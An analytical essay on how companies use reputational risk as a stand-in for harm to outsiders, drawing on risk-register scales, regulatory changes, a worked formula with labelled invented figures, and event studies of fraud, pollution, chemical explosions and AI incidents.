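# Reputational risk as a corporate proxy for harm to the public

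## How harm to the public enters a company's risk register

Reputational risk is the chance that a worse opinion of a company will cost it money, permissions or people. Many companies also treat it as a proxy for public harm, that is, for death, injury, loss or other damage to people outside the company. (A proxy is a quantity that stands in for another one that is harder to observe, or that nobody has the job of measuring.) The substitution happens in the risk register, the table where a company lists its risks and usually scores them. Imagine a firm that makes electric delivery carts, which share the pavement with pedestrians. One row of its register might look like this:

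| Risk | Likelihood (1–5) | Impact (1–5) | Score | What the impact consists of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fault: cart may injure bystanders | 2 | 4 | 8 | Adverse media coverage, loss of customers, regulatory action |

The first column mentions the bystanders, but the last does not. This can happen without anyone at the firm being callous, because the impact column is for damage to the firm. The manager who fills in the row considers what would follow an injury, then lists and scores the reactions that would hurt the business. Backlash here means reactions to a company's conduct, by customers, media, regulators, staff, investors or voters, that are harmful to the business. The 4 in the table is a forecast of backlash. It could still be a decent guide to how badly the bystanders would fare, provided that worse injuries bring worse backlash.

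The row leaves out what economists call an externality, a cost of a company's activity that falls on people outside the transaction and is not included in the price. Here it falls on the pedestrian, who neither bought nor sold the cart. Unless a court, a regulator or an angry customer makes the firm pay, the pedestrian or their insurer pays the hospital bill and the price of carts stays the same. Backlash is one way the firm can end up bearing some of that cost.

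### The scores and what they measure

The register is one part of enterprise risk management (ERM), the company-wide process of listing, scoring and treating whatever could stop the company meeting its objectives. Risk managers used to concentrate on insurance and on risks that a firm could trade away in financial markets. *Corporate Reputational Risk and Enterprise Risk Management* (Pagach and Warr, 2009) describes how managers using ERM look at all the firm's risks together and try to keep the total within what the firm is willing to bear. *Supporting Strategic Success through Enterprise-Wide Reputation Risk Management* (Gatzert and Schmit, 2015) compares several ERM frameworks and identifies four elements: a strategy, which includes how much risk the company will accept; an assessment of the risks, which includes the register; rules about who is responsible for each risk; and a culture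 in which staff are alert to risks.

Companies seldom publish their risk registers, but some universities and colleges publish the scales behind theirs. Fleming College's *Risk Score = Likelihood Rating x Impact Rating* rates likelihood from 1, for something that may happen within 25 years, to 5, for something practically certain. An impact of 5 means a loss of more than $3.5 million or, in the reputation column, widespread and long-lasting media coverage. A disaster that happens once in 25 years therefore scores 5 (1 × 5), the same as a trivial nuisance that is practically certain (5 × 1). The top impact band has no upper limit, so losses of $4 million and $400 million both rate a 5.

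Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity* grades damage to reputation in the same way, by the reach of the news, from brief local attention to lasting national or international coverage. But it also has a row for health and safety, which runs from first aid to disability and death, so a register can record injuries on their own scale. COSO is a committee of American accounting and auditing bodies whose ERM framework many companies follow. According to FM magazine's *COSO shows how to put risk assessment into practice*, a COSO paper recommends rating the organisation's vulnerability and the speed of onset alongside impact and likelihood. Those added ratings give a better picture of the danger to the organisation, but they don't measure harm to the public.

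The inward-looking impact column follows from how the main frameworks define risk. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international standard numbered 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and a consequence as an outcome of an event "affecting objectives". The objectives are the organisation's, so an injury that leaves them untouched has no consequence in ISO's sense, however bad it is for the injured person. COSO's framework is similar. According to the overview hosted by the University of Montana, a company identifies risks that may affect its strategy and business objectives, and ranks them by severity in light of its own appetite for risk. COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development later produced a guide specifically to environmental and social risks, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2018), but its introduction still presents these as risks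 to an entity's profitability, success and survival.

A company can still count harm to outsiders under ISO 31000. ISO's definition of a stakeholder includes anyone affected by a decision, customer or not, and ISO advises organisations to involve stakeholders and consider their views. A note to the definition of risk also allows for different kinds of objectives. If the cart maker adopted "injure no pedestrians" as an objective, it would have to score the injury in its own right. But the company chooses its objectives, and if they are revenue, growth and keeping its licences, an injury to a pedestrian counts only so far as it threatens one of them.

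### What reputational risk means

The most useful exact definition of reputational risk comes from American bank supervision. Pagach and Warr quote the Federal Reserve's definition of it as "the potential that negative publicity regarding an institution's business practices, whether true or not," will shrink the customer base, bring costly litigation or reduce revenue. In *Rating the Adequacy of Risk Management Processes and Internal Controls* (1995), the Fed told bank examiners to grade each bank's risk management on a five-point scale from 1996. The guidelines attached to that letter referred to reputational risk until 2025.

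This definition covers damage to the bank caused by publicity, regardless of whether anybody suffered. It includes a false rumour that drives away depositors, but excludes a real loss to customers, at least until somebody reports it. Some definitions are broader. Gatzert and Schmit quote one by Scott and Walsham from 2005 that extends to anything bearing on "aspects of what humans value". Even under that definition, damage is a reputational risk only if people might associate the organisation with it.

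Backlash reaches the company through several channels:

- **Customers** buy less, pay less or leave. Gatzert and Schmit cite studies in which a good reputation raises what customers are willing to pay, how loyal they are and how warmly they talk about the firm.
- **Investors** and lenders ask for better terms, or stay away. A company with a good name generally finds capital more easily and more cheaply.
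- **Staff** quit, or never apply. Better-regarded firms attract more applicants, and stronger ones.
- **Regulators** open investigations, impose penalties or withhold permissions.
- **Media** take no money from the company themselves. They matter because their coverage changes what the other groups do.

Suppliers also belong on the list, since they often give better contract terms to a buyer with a good reputation. Much of the research on these channels measures what a company gains from a good reputation, so the claim that it loses as much when its reputation falls is an inference.

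Gatzert and Schmit call reputational risk a "risk of risks" because it usually starts with something else going wrong. In their method, a company traces how each underlying risk could affect stakeholders' perceptions, then their behaviour, and then the company's finances, for example through lower revenue or more expensive capital. They borrow three terms from insurance. The peril is the cause of a loss, the exposure is what the company could lose, and a hazard is a condition that makes the loss more likely or larger. In a reputational crisis, the peril is the crisis event and the exposure is the company's reputation, and the company measures its loss by the financial effect. In the delivery cart example, the pedestrian's injury is part of the peril. The method is a sensible way to protect a company, but it misleads a reader of the register who treats the financial effect as a measure of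 how serious the injury was.

Researchers' measurements have the same slant. Pagach and Warr aimed to study reputation from the standpoint of different stakeholders, and tracked firms that had appointed a chief risk officer (158 appointments between 1990 and 2005). For investors, they used measures such as debt ratings and the probability of bankruptcy. For customers, they used market share and *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies, and for employees, growth in jobs and wages. They chose these groups because each plays a major role in a firm's success. The study has no variable for people who live downwind of a firm's factory but have never bought from the firm, lent to it or worked for it.

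Chapelle and Rollins, in *Managing reputation and stakeholders*, write that every organisation they have worked with includes reputational impact in its risk matrix, but none defines it precisely. At many financial firms, they report, reputational damage simply means bad press. They had not met a single financial company that had tried to measure how such damage changes what customers, regulators or staff do. Their evidence is their own experience with these firms, not a survey, and firms that measure reputational damage well may have less need of advisers. But if they are right about even a fair share of the industry, the impact score at many firms is a guess at press coverage, used as a proxy for the cost of backlash, which is itself a proxy for harm to the public.

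American bank regulators have now abandoned the concept, partly for this reason. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced in June 2025 that reputational risk would no longer be part of its bank examinations. In April 2026 two other agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted a rule against criticising or penalising a bank on grounds of reputation. They explained, in the text published by the FDIC (2026), that supervisors had not been able to predict how the public would react to a bank's decisions or to explain how a bank should measure the risk, and that banks had not managed to explain it in their own risk programmes either. The OCC also found that its reputation ratings did not help to forecast bank failures once it accounted for the standard ratings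 of a bank's condition. Goodwin's *FDIC, OCC, and Federal Reserve Announce Removal of Reputation Risk* (2026) reports that in June 2026 all three agencies announced that they had removed the term from a range of joint guidance.

I would not be fair to treat this as a neutral verdict on measurement.

The agencies were also responding to an executive order against "debanking", the closing of accounts over customers' politics, religion or lawful line of business, and they were arguing for a rule they wanted. Bank failure is also a demanding test, since a scandal can seriously harm a bank without causing it to fail. The rule applies only to the agencies, so banks remain free to keep reputation in their risk registers.

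Some of the rule's opponents valued reputational risk, a measure of danger to the bank, as a proxy for harm to its customers. They told the agencies that supervising banks for reputational risk helped deter predatory practices, such as opening fraudulent accounts, and let examiners step in early. The agencies replied that the laws against such practices still stood and that examiners would keep checking compliance with them.

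### AI in company filings

Outsiders rarely see a company's risk register, but American listed companies also describe their main risks in a public annual report, Form 10-K. *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500*, released in October 2025 by The Conference Board, a business research group, covers S&P 500 filings from 2023 to 2025. According to the group's press release, *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a material risk in filings available by mid-August 2025, up from 12% in 2023. More companies cited reputational risk (38%) than any other kind, including cybersecurity (20%).

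The companies' reasons are more informative than the headline figure. The largest group, 45 companies, feared for their reputation if AI projects failed to deliver what they had promised or fitted badly into the business. Such failures may disappoint people but need not harm them. Another 42 cited errors and inappropriate responses from AI that deals directly with consumers, and 24 cited the mishandling of private data. Only six appear under unsettled legal questions, a category that includes both copyright in training data and liability for harm caused by autonomous systems.

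Brian Campbell, who leads the Conference Board's governance centre, gave "an unsafe output, a biased decision, or a failed rollout" as examples of a lapse that can lead to customer backlash, investor doubts and regulatory scrutiny. An unsafe output might put someone in hospital, while a failed rollout may harm only shareholders, but a company groups these events together because it expects the same people to react to them. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2025) saw something similar when they reviewed the findings for the law firm Jones Walker in *What Corporate America Fears About AI*. Many companies described the risk that people would think they had used AI irresponsibly, rather than the risk of the malfunction itself.

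All this is weak evidence of what managers believe. Lee and colleagues caution that companies draft these passages defensively and often in light of what their peers disclose, so much of the jump from 12% to 72% may come from lawyers reading one another's filings. Companies also write a 10-K for investors, who want to know what could lose them money, so even a board deeply worried about injuring the public would have to describe the injury there as a threat to the business. The company's internal register might list harm to the public separately, but the filing would not show it.

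## What must happen before harm becomes a loss to the company

Suppose the brakes on the imaginary maker's delivery carts sometimes fail, and the tyres shed a fine dust that damages the lungs of people who walk beside the carts every day. The dust may well hurt more people than the brakes do. But a failed brake will probably cost the firm money within weeks, because the pedestrian knows that a cart hit them, the firm's name is on its side, and the shops that hire the carts can switch to a rival. The dust may never cost the firm anything. People with a cough may not see a doctor, the doctor may blame traffic fumes, and a shop that hears about the dust has little reason to give up a cheap cart.

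Harm to the public becomes a loss to the company only if several things happen. Somebody must notice the harm and trace it to the company. The news must then reach people who care and can impose a loss on the company, and they must act soon enough to matter to the managers making the decision. If any of these steps fails, the company loses little or nothing, however badly people have suffered.

### The links in the chain

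People can be harmed without noticing it. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) described how injuries turn into legal disputes through naming, blaming and claiming. A person names an injury by recognising that something has harmed them, then blames somebody for it, then asks that somebody for a remedy. For example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when the workers stopped regarding their breathlessness as normal. According to Felstiner and colleagues, only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most of the rest drop out early. They add that unnoticed injuries are hard to count because a researcher who asks workers about their breathing may alert them to a problem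 they had missed.

Even when everybody notices a disaster, the company may escape blame. Shapira (2016), in *Reputation Through Litigation*, describes a study of air crashes by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney. When the *Wall Street Journal* blamed a crash on something like poor maintenance, the airline's share price fell sharply. When the newspaper blamed the weather or a mistake by airport ground crew, the market did not react. So for harm to become a loss to the company, people must know that the company was involved and also believe that it could have prevented the harm.

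The next step toward a loss depends on who hears about the harm. As Shapira points out, the groups that can cause a company losses act mainly out of self-interest. They consider what the news implies for their own future dealings with the company. A lender who learns that the cart maker hid its brake failures will wonder what else it is hiding. A shop that hears about the dust learns how the firm treats strangers, but may learn little about how the firm treats shops.

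In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales divide the process differently. They studied the chemical company DuPont, which released a toxic substance called PFOA from a plant in West Virginia for about six decades. They argue that reputation can deter pollution only if somebody has access to the damning information (revelation) and is able and willing to spread it (diffusion), the company's stakeholders find it credible (certification), and enough of them are prepared to act on it (motivation). Without diffusion, one scientist or one sick neighbour can know the truth for years while the company loses no money. Shapira and Zingales conclude that the threat to reputation works when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and fails when it is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic.

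Timing matters partly because managers leave. DuPont's executives made their most important decision about PFOA in 1984, but serious press coverage didn't begin until 2003. By then, Shapira and Zingales found, 19 of the 29 people who sat on the board in 1984 had died or retired from professional life, so a scandal could no longer do much to their careers.

### A formula for the loss

A simple formula combines the links:

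Expected loss = H × d × a × v / (1 + r)^t

- H is the cost of the harm to the public, in money.
- d, for detection, is the chance that somebody notices the harm.
- a, for attribution, is the chance that people trace the harm to the company once somebody has noticed it.
- v, for leverage, is the loss that people who mind then inflict on the company, as a fraction of H.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the company marks down future money.
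- t is the delay, in years, before the company bears the loss.

Here a is the chance of attribution given detection. Multiplying it by d, the chance of detection, is therefore correct even if detection and attribution tend to happen together, as they do when a journalist uncovers a harm and its source in the same investigation. A manager who estimates the overall chance that people will trace the harm to the company, and then multiplies by d, counts the doubt about detection twice.

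Shapira and Zingales use a similar formula, taken from the economist Gary Becker's theory of deterrence. In their model, a company that cares only about shareholder value continues a harmful practice if B > π(L + R), where B is the benefit to the company, π the probability of detection, L the legal damages and R the loss of future business. The formula above splits π into detection and attribution, leaves out legal damages and expresses the reputational loss as a fraction of H, so that one can compare the company's loss with the public's.

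This is a large simplification, because it implies that the company loses exactly H when detection, attribution and leverage are all 1 and there is no delay. In practice the loss may differ from H, because customers don't calculate the victims' losses before deciding how much business to withdraw. H is still a useful benchmark, for a reason that *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) sets out. Suppose a firm spends x on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident that does harm h. The total expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. If the firm has to pay h after every accident, its own expected cost is the same, so the level of care that minimizes the firm's cost also minimizes society's.

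The share registered is the company's expected loss from backlash divided by the cost of the harm to the public. Under the formula, it equals d × a × v / (1 + r)^t. At 100%, a profit-seeking company has as much reason to prevent the harm as the public does. At 5%, the company stops spending on safety while the next dollar would still prevent up to $20 of harm. The likelihood of an accident doesn't affect the share, because it scales both the company's expected loss and the public's. The size of the harm doesn't affect it either, at least until the losses exceed what the company can pay.

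### Five harms with invented figures

All the figures in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves. The discount rate is 7%.

| Harm | Cost to the public | d | a | v | Delay | Company's expected loss | Share registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to customers this year | $100m | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | None | $77m | 77% |
| Harm that surfaces in 25 years | $100m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 25 years | $3.7m | 3.7% |
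| Harm spread thin over many people | $100m | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | None | $4.5m | 4.5% |
| Harm to people without a voice | $100m | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | None | $2.3m | 2.3% |
| Embarrassing output from a chatbot | $0.1m | – | – | – | None | $20m | 20,000% |

For the harm that surfaces in 25 years, the three fractions reduce $100m to $20m, and discounting at 7% a year then divides that by about 5.4. The chatbot's $20m is assumed rather than calculated from the formula. To produce it, v would have to be 200 even if detection and attribution were certain, which breaks the rule that fully exposed harm costs the company H. Real backlash can also cost the company more or less than H.

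Suppose a $10m fix would completely prevent the harm in each case. A company that compares this price with its own expected loss buys the fix in two cases, the injury to customers and the chatbot's embarrassing output. It spends $20m and prevents $100.1m of harm, $0.1m of it from the chatbot. It turns down the other three fixes, which would have prevented $300m of harm for $30m.

The $10m fix would be worthwhile for the public even if distant harm were discounted at the same 7%. If the injuries happen in 25 years' time, $100m of harm then is worth about $18m today. If people are already falling ill but nobody will realise it for 25 years, there is no case for discounting the harm.

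The company neglects each of the three harms for a different reason. If the delayed harm came to light within about ten years, the company would buy the fix, since $20m discounted over ten years is still a little more than $10m. For the harm spread thin, either certain detection or certain attribution would be enough, because it would raise the expected loss to $15m. For the harm to people without a voice, the company would expect to lose only $5m even if detection and attribution were both perfect, because almost nobody who can hurt the company cares about the harm.

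Different figures would lead to different decisions, and I would not put much weight on a share registered calculated to the nearest per cent. If d, a and v could each be out by a factor of two, their product could be out by a factor of eight. But the share can be low without extreme assumptions. If d, a and v are each 70%, the company bears about a third of the cost.

DuPont faced a similar decision in 1984. Shapira and Zingales estimate that an incinerator to limit its emissions would have cost about $19m in present value, while the damage to the health of people living nearby was at least $369m. DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion in legal sanctions over the following decades, but discounted to 1984 at 9.8%, these were worth only about $100m. Leaving reputation aside, an executive who cared only about shareholder value would have built the incinerator only if the chance of detection and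 punishment was above 19%.

They think it unlikely that anyone at DuPont put the chance that high. Four improbable events led to the company's exposure. In one of them, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies decided to sue one. They note that four independent events, each with a 50% probability, all happen only 6.25% of the time. I find this step weaker than the rest of the calculation. Any outcome looks improbable once you list the details that led to it, and a different lawyer or a leak might have exposed DuPont anyway. They acknowledge that they can't confirm what probability the executives had in mind.

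### Three jobs for a proxy

Managers might use expected backlash to notice a harm that nobody has listed yet, to rank harms so that the worst get attention first, and to decide how much to spend on preventing each one. To notice a harm, the company only has to register a large enough share of it for somebody to see it. Ranking requires that share to be roughly the same for every harm, and sound spending decisions require it to be close to 100%. A company that registered a tenth of every harm would rank them all perfectly but spend too little on preventing each one.

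| Harm | Noticing | Ranking | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to customers this year | Works | Works | Mostly works: the company would pay up to $77m |
| Harm that surfaces in 25 years | Fails: no complaints for decades | Fails: below the chatbot | Fails: no fix |
| Harm spread thin | Fails: no complaint stands out | Fails: below the chatbot | Fails: no fix |
| Harm to people without a voice | Works about half the time | Fails: below the chatbot | Fails: no fix |
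| Embarrassing output | Works | Fails: above three harms 1,000 times as large | Fails: $10m to prevent $0.1m of harm |

Whether the company would notice a harm is a matter of judgment. Somebody can calculate an expected loss of $3.7m from the distant harm only if they already have that harm in mind. A manager who looks for risks by asking who might be angry with the company next year is unlikely to think of it. Injuries to people without a voice are different, since somebody notices them half the time and usually knows who caused them. The company can know all about such a harm and still give it a low score.

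A company that misranks harms can do as much damage as one that spends too little on preventing them. Shapira writes that a company can lose a lot of business over a minor misdeed and very little over a bigger one. He cites a study of accounting irregularities in which the press paid more attention to how well known a company was than to the size of the discrepancy. Managers choosing between two harmful options may therefore pick the worse one. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, discuss this problem as marginal deterrence. If the penalty for releasing a lot of pollutant into a river is no higher than the penalty for releasing a little, a polluter who is going to release some anyway has no reason to release less.

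When the penalty is backlash, a company can even have an incentive to do more harm. Suppose, with the same invented figures, that a design change spares the customers but injures people who can't make themselves heard, and raises the harm to the public from $100m to $200m. The company's expected loss would fall from $77m to $4.5m, so its risk register would show a large improvement.

### Legal liability

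Damages are a separate cost from backlash, although the Federal Reserve's old definition of reputational risk covered both. People can cause a reputational loss by taking their business elsewhere, even if they have no evidence and were not harmed themselves. For the company to be legally liable, a claimant must prove that it caused the harm and, under the usual negligence rule, that it took too little care. Shavell gives the example of a firm that has polluted an area where people develop cancer. The firm is liable only for the cancers it caused, since making it pay for every case might shut down production that does more good than harm.

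In principle, liability could make up for weak backlash. *Environmental violations, optimal deterrence, and reputational costs*, an outline of research on polluting companies, gives the standard benchmark that legal sanctions and reputational penalties should together equal the social cost of the activity. By that standard, a company whose losses from backlash equal only 4% of the harm it causes would still have the right incentive if it expected to pay the other 96% in damages and fines.

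Courts can also raise damages to make up for the chance that a company escapes paying. Shavell shows that if a company has to pay for a harm h only with probability q, damages of h/q restore the right incentive. Polinsky and Shavell give the same rule for fines and trace it back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. In the invented example, the chance that somebody notices the delayed harm and traces it to the company is 0.5 × 0.5, or one in four, so the fine should be $400m. If the company wouldn't have to pay until 25 years later, the fine would have to be about $2.2 billion. A legislature could at least consider such a multiplier, but nobody can make the public react more strongly to offset a company's low chance of being caught.

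But liability depends on some of the same links as backlash. Victims who don't know who hurt them can't sue, which is why Polinsky and Shavell think society needs public investigators for many environmental and safety violations. Shavell also describes a case in which a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would certainly prevent it, but the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. No victim sues, so the firm has no reason to take the precaution. When harm is spread across many people, each loss may be too small to sue over, even if the total is $100m.

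Lawsuits and backlash also affect each other. A court case can force a company to hand over internal emails that show what its managers knew and when. Shapira argues that such evidence helps outsiders judge the company more accurately, so a lawsuit can improve both detection and attribution. A secret settlement has the opposite effect. According to Shapira and Zingales, chemical companies have long offered higher payments to victims who agree to strict confidentiality. The company then pays for the harm to those victims without its customers or other victims finding out.

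Proof matters for careful companies too. Polinsky and Shavell point out that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence, because deterrence depends on the difference between the penalty for misbehaving and the penalty for behaving well. They are writing about courts, but the same reasoning applies to public backlash. A cart maker that expects the same outrage over a false rumour as over a real brake failure gains less from fixing its brakes.

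### Moral concern

Some managers would fix the tyres simply because the dust makes people ill. Shapira distinguishes lost business from two kinds of moral sanction: the shame that other people inflict and the guilt that a wrongdoer feels. Shame, like backlash, requires other people to know about the harm, but guilt can still influence a manager when there is no chance of detection and therefore no expected loss.

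It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is acting out of moral concern or concern for its reputation. A company that fixes its brakes may be protecting pedestrians, its name or both, and it will probably cite pedestrian safety in public whatever its motive. The difference matters when managers are confident that nobody will ever find out about a harm. A manager who looks only at the register then has no reason to spend the $10m, but one who feels responsible for the people breathing the dust still does.

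## Where backlash follows harm and where it does not

Backlash can punish a company faster than the law can. Investors can mark down its shares within hours of a news report, while a lawsuit may take years, and backlash does not require anyone to pass a statute first. When a company has cheated its customers or investors, the lost business can also cost it several times as much as the fines. A manager who worries about reputation therefore has a strong reason not to cheat the people the company deals with, but the evidence that this worry protects anyone else is much weaker.

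### How economists measure the penalty

Most of the evidence comes from event studies, which estimate how much value a company loses when bad news about it comes out. Suppose the cart maker is listed on a stock exchange, and a newspaper reports its brake failures on a day when the market rises 1%. The company's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, so they should have risen 1.2%, but they fell 4%. The gap of 5.2 percentage points is the abnormal return. If the company was worth $500m, the news cost its shareholders $26m.

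The abnormal return is R – (α + βM), where R is the return on the company's shares that day, M is the return on the market, β is how strongly the shares usually follow the market, and α is their average daily return apart from market movements. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, estimated α and β from each company's returns between the 190th and the 10th day before an accident. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over two or three days, in case some investors are slow to hear the news, and then average them over many companies, because a single share price also moves for other reasons.

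The fall in value includes the fines, damages and clean-up costs that investors expect the company to pay. The reputational penalty is the rest of the fall. If these costs account for $10m of the cart maker's $26m fall in value, its reputational penalty is $16m.

A remainder like this includes any loss the researcher did not subtract. If the news also showed that the company was less profitable than it had claimed, its shares would fall even if no customer or lender changed their behaviour. The method can also miss part of the penalty, because investors who already suspected the brake failures will have pushed the share price down before the newspaper reported them.

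### Cheating investors and customers

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 enforcement actions for misstated accounts that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Department of Justice began between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss was a correction, as investors learned what the company would have been worth with honest accounts. Expected legal penalties made up another 8.8% of the loss. The remaining two-thirds, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, came from lost reputation, which meant lower sales and worse terms from suppliers and lenders. In 354 of the 585 cases, the company itself paid no fine or civil settlement.

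The same figures can be used to roughly estimate the share registered, the ratio of expected backlash to harm. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar once caught, plus another $2.71 in reputation. If the inflated dollar is a fair measure of the harm to investors, the share registered is 271% for a company that is certain to get caught. Karpoff, Lee and Martin compared the number of enforcement actions with the number of companies that restated their accounts, and very roughly estimated the chance of getting caught at between 40% and 80%. At those odds, the share registered is still between about 110% and 220%.

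The inflation is an imperfect measure of harm, because investors who sold at the inflated price gained from the fraud. The true chance of getting caught is also probably lower than assumed, because companies whose fraud never came to light had no reason to restate their accounts. But it would have to drop below 37% before the expected reputational loss was smaller than the inflation, so backlash is a serious deterrent for this kind of misconduct.

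It is less clear that backlash works without a regulator. The government had caught every company in the sample, and much of what investors knew about the fraud came from the government's case. A post on CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) criticises settlements in which a company neither admits nor denies the SEC's allegations, because they give outsiders too little information to judge the company.

### Harming strangers

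Pollution usually harms people who have no dealings with the company. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies' market value fell when news of a violation came out, but only by about as much as the legal penalties. They concluded that the law does much more than reputation to discipline polluters.

Mirova's *Do polluting firms pay a reputational price, or just the fine?*, an asset manager's summary of the study, gives the main figures. The sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Shares fell 1.69% on average over the two days around the first report of an allegation. Where penalties were known, the average fine or damages award was $13.2m, and the average clean-up or compliance cost was $93.6m. Together these penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the average fall in value was 0.62%.

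Shareholders can't have lost less than the company paid, so investors had probably expected some of the cost before the first report. Without the cases that reached the newspapers only when the company settled, about a fifth of the fall in share value was left over as a reputational penalty, and that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small reputational penalty may therefore exist, but for misstated accounts the penalty was two-thirds of a much larger fall.

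Mirova points out that these cases predate social media and most sustainable investing, either of which might have made investors and customers less forgiving. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study, confirmed its results and applied the same method to more recent violations. Share prices fell by less than before. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to what the companies were worth, and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant, so it did not clearly make up the difference.

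Customers punish a company for false accounts or bad products but not for poisoning a river. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, an earlier working paper on 283 of these violations, attribute the difference to who bears the harm. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, the fishermen downstream suffer, but they aren't its customers and have no purchases to withdraw. The company's customers could stop buying, but they have little reason to, because the dumping doesn't affect the quality of the plating. By contrast, the American retailer Sears lost money after customers learned of systematic fraud at its car repair centres, because they didn't want to be overcharged themselves.

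This trading-partner explanation allows for exceptions, and Karpoff, Lott and Rankine list ways a company could still lose business by harming strangers. Customers might suspect that a company that falsifies its emissions data also skimps on the quality of its products. A town might refuse to host a waste incinerator run by a company with a bad record. Some customers might boycott the company on principle. All of these things happen, but in their data they don't add up to a measurable penalty on average.

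Misstated accounts also show that managers lied, whereas a tank can leak at an honest company. This difference weakens the comparison between fraud and pollution, because investors may be punishing dishonesty rather than harm to trading partners.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017) avoids some of these problems by looking at a single industry. It covers companies penalised by the United Kingdom's financial regulators, who make only one public announcement per case and give full information on the penalty. That makes it easier to separate the fine from the lost reputation. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. The study found no link between reputational losses and misconduct that harmed third parties. This is the best evidence for the trading-partner explanation, although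 it comes from finance, where the harm is mostly lost money rather than damage to health.

Backlash against polluters may also be a poor way to rank harms. In the larger sample of 478 violations, the fall in share value was related to the size of the fine or damages, but not to the cost of the clean-up or the type of harm. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine found an average fine or damages award of $9.4m but a median of only $600,000, and no robust link between the penalty and the characteristics of the violation. The study's measures of those characteristics were crude, such as whether the pollution went into air or water, so the fines may have been more closely related to the number of people hurt than the study could show. To forecast the financial cost of a leak, a manager must still mostly forecast what a court or regulator will do.

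### Explosions at chemical plants

The strongest evidence that backlash can grow with harm comes from highly visible disasters. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their value, or about $306m, over two days. Each additional death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of $164m (95% confidence interval $86m to $242m). A toxic release was associated with a loss of about $1 billion, though with a very wide interval of $190m to $1.82 billion. Laguna (2009), in *Unexpected Media Coverage and Stock Market Outcomes*, found that news coverage of such explosions also increased with the damage to people and the environment.

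The $164m is not a reputational penalty, because Capelle-Blancard and Laguna did not subtract legal costs. It therefore need not contradict the pollution studies, even though the neighbours of a chemical plant are rarely its customers. Investors may have expected higher damages after deadlier accidents, and a bigger explosion is also likely to stop production for longer. Many of the victims were probably workers, who do have dealings with the company. When a BP refinery in Texas exploded in 2005, all 15 people who died were workers.

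Customers and insurers also learn from an explosion that the company may not run its plants safely, which could mean late deliveries and expensive claims. In line with this, companies that had already had several accidents lost more value than companies with clean records, where investors could still put the explosion down to bad luck. Customers and insurers learn less from a slow leak into a river, and nothing from a slow leak that nobody reports, like DuPont's.

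Legal costs may not explain the whole loss. A toxic release was associated with a loss about ten times the average fine and clean-up bill reported in the older pollution studies. But most cases in those studies were much smaller than a chemical plant explosion, so the legal costs of an explosion could also have been ten times as large. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna leave the question open.

Even their clear result about casualties has limits. Only ten of the 64 explosions caused a statistically significant fall on their own, so the pattern holds across the sample but may not help a manager predict the loss from the next accident. Six months after the accidents, the additional loss for a toxic release had grown to 12%, but the number of casualties no longer had a significant effect. The loss per death also varies widely between studies. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna cite a study of American air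 crashes between 1960 and 1985 that put it at $38,000 per death or serious injury, in 1985 dollars. Inflation explains only a small part of the gap between that figure and $164m.

### AI incidents

Studies of AI incidents are few and recent, but they mostly fit the trading-partner explanation. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, ran an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, and they fell more at smaller companies and in more recent years. Accuracy failures lowered prices the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

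That order makes sense for an investor, because an inaccurate service disappoints paying customers, while the person an unfair hiring tool rejects is usually not a customer. It is much less convincing as a ranking of harm to the public, since a safety failure can kill somebody and a wrong answer is often just a nuisance. The order also depends on which incidents happened to occur. Song and colleagues' sample may have included many trivial safety failures and some spectacular errors of accuracy.

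*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a far larger effect, an average short-term abnormal loss of 21% across five American companies. Losses that large are probably not typical of AI incidents at banks. With only five companies, one very bad week at one of them could account for much of the average.

Research on cyberattacks, which have a longer history than AI incidents, gives another reason to be careful. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint on attacks between 2012 and 2022, adjusts for two common problems. Share prices become more volatile around bad news, and companies' shares tend to move together, so 50 falls in the same week are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. After these adjustments, the preprint reports no statistically significant abnormal returns across the market. Some of the reported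 effects of AI incidents might also shrink after the same adjustments.

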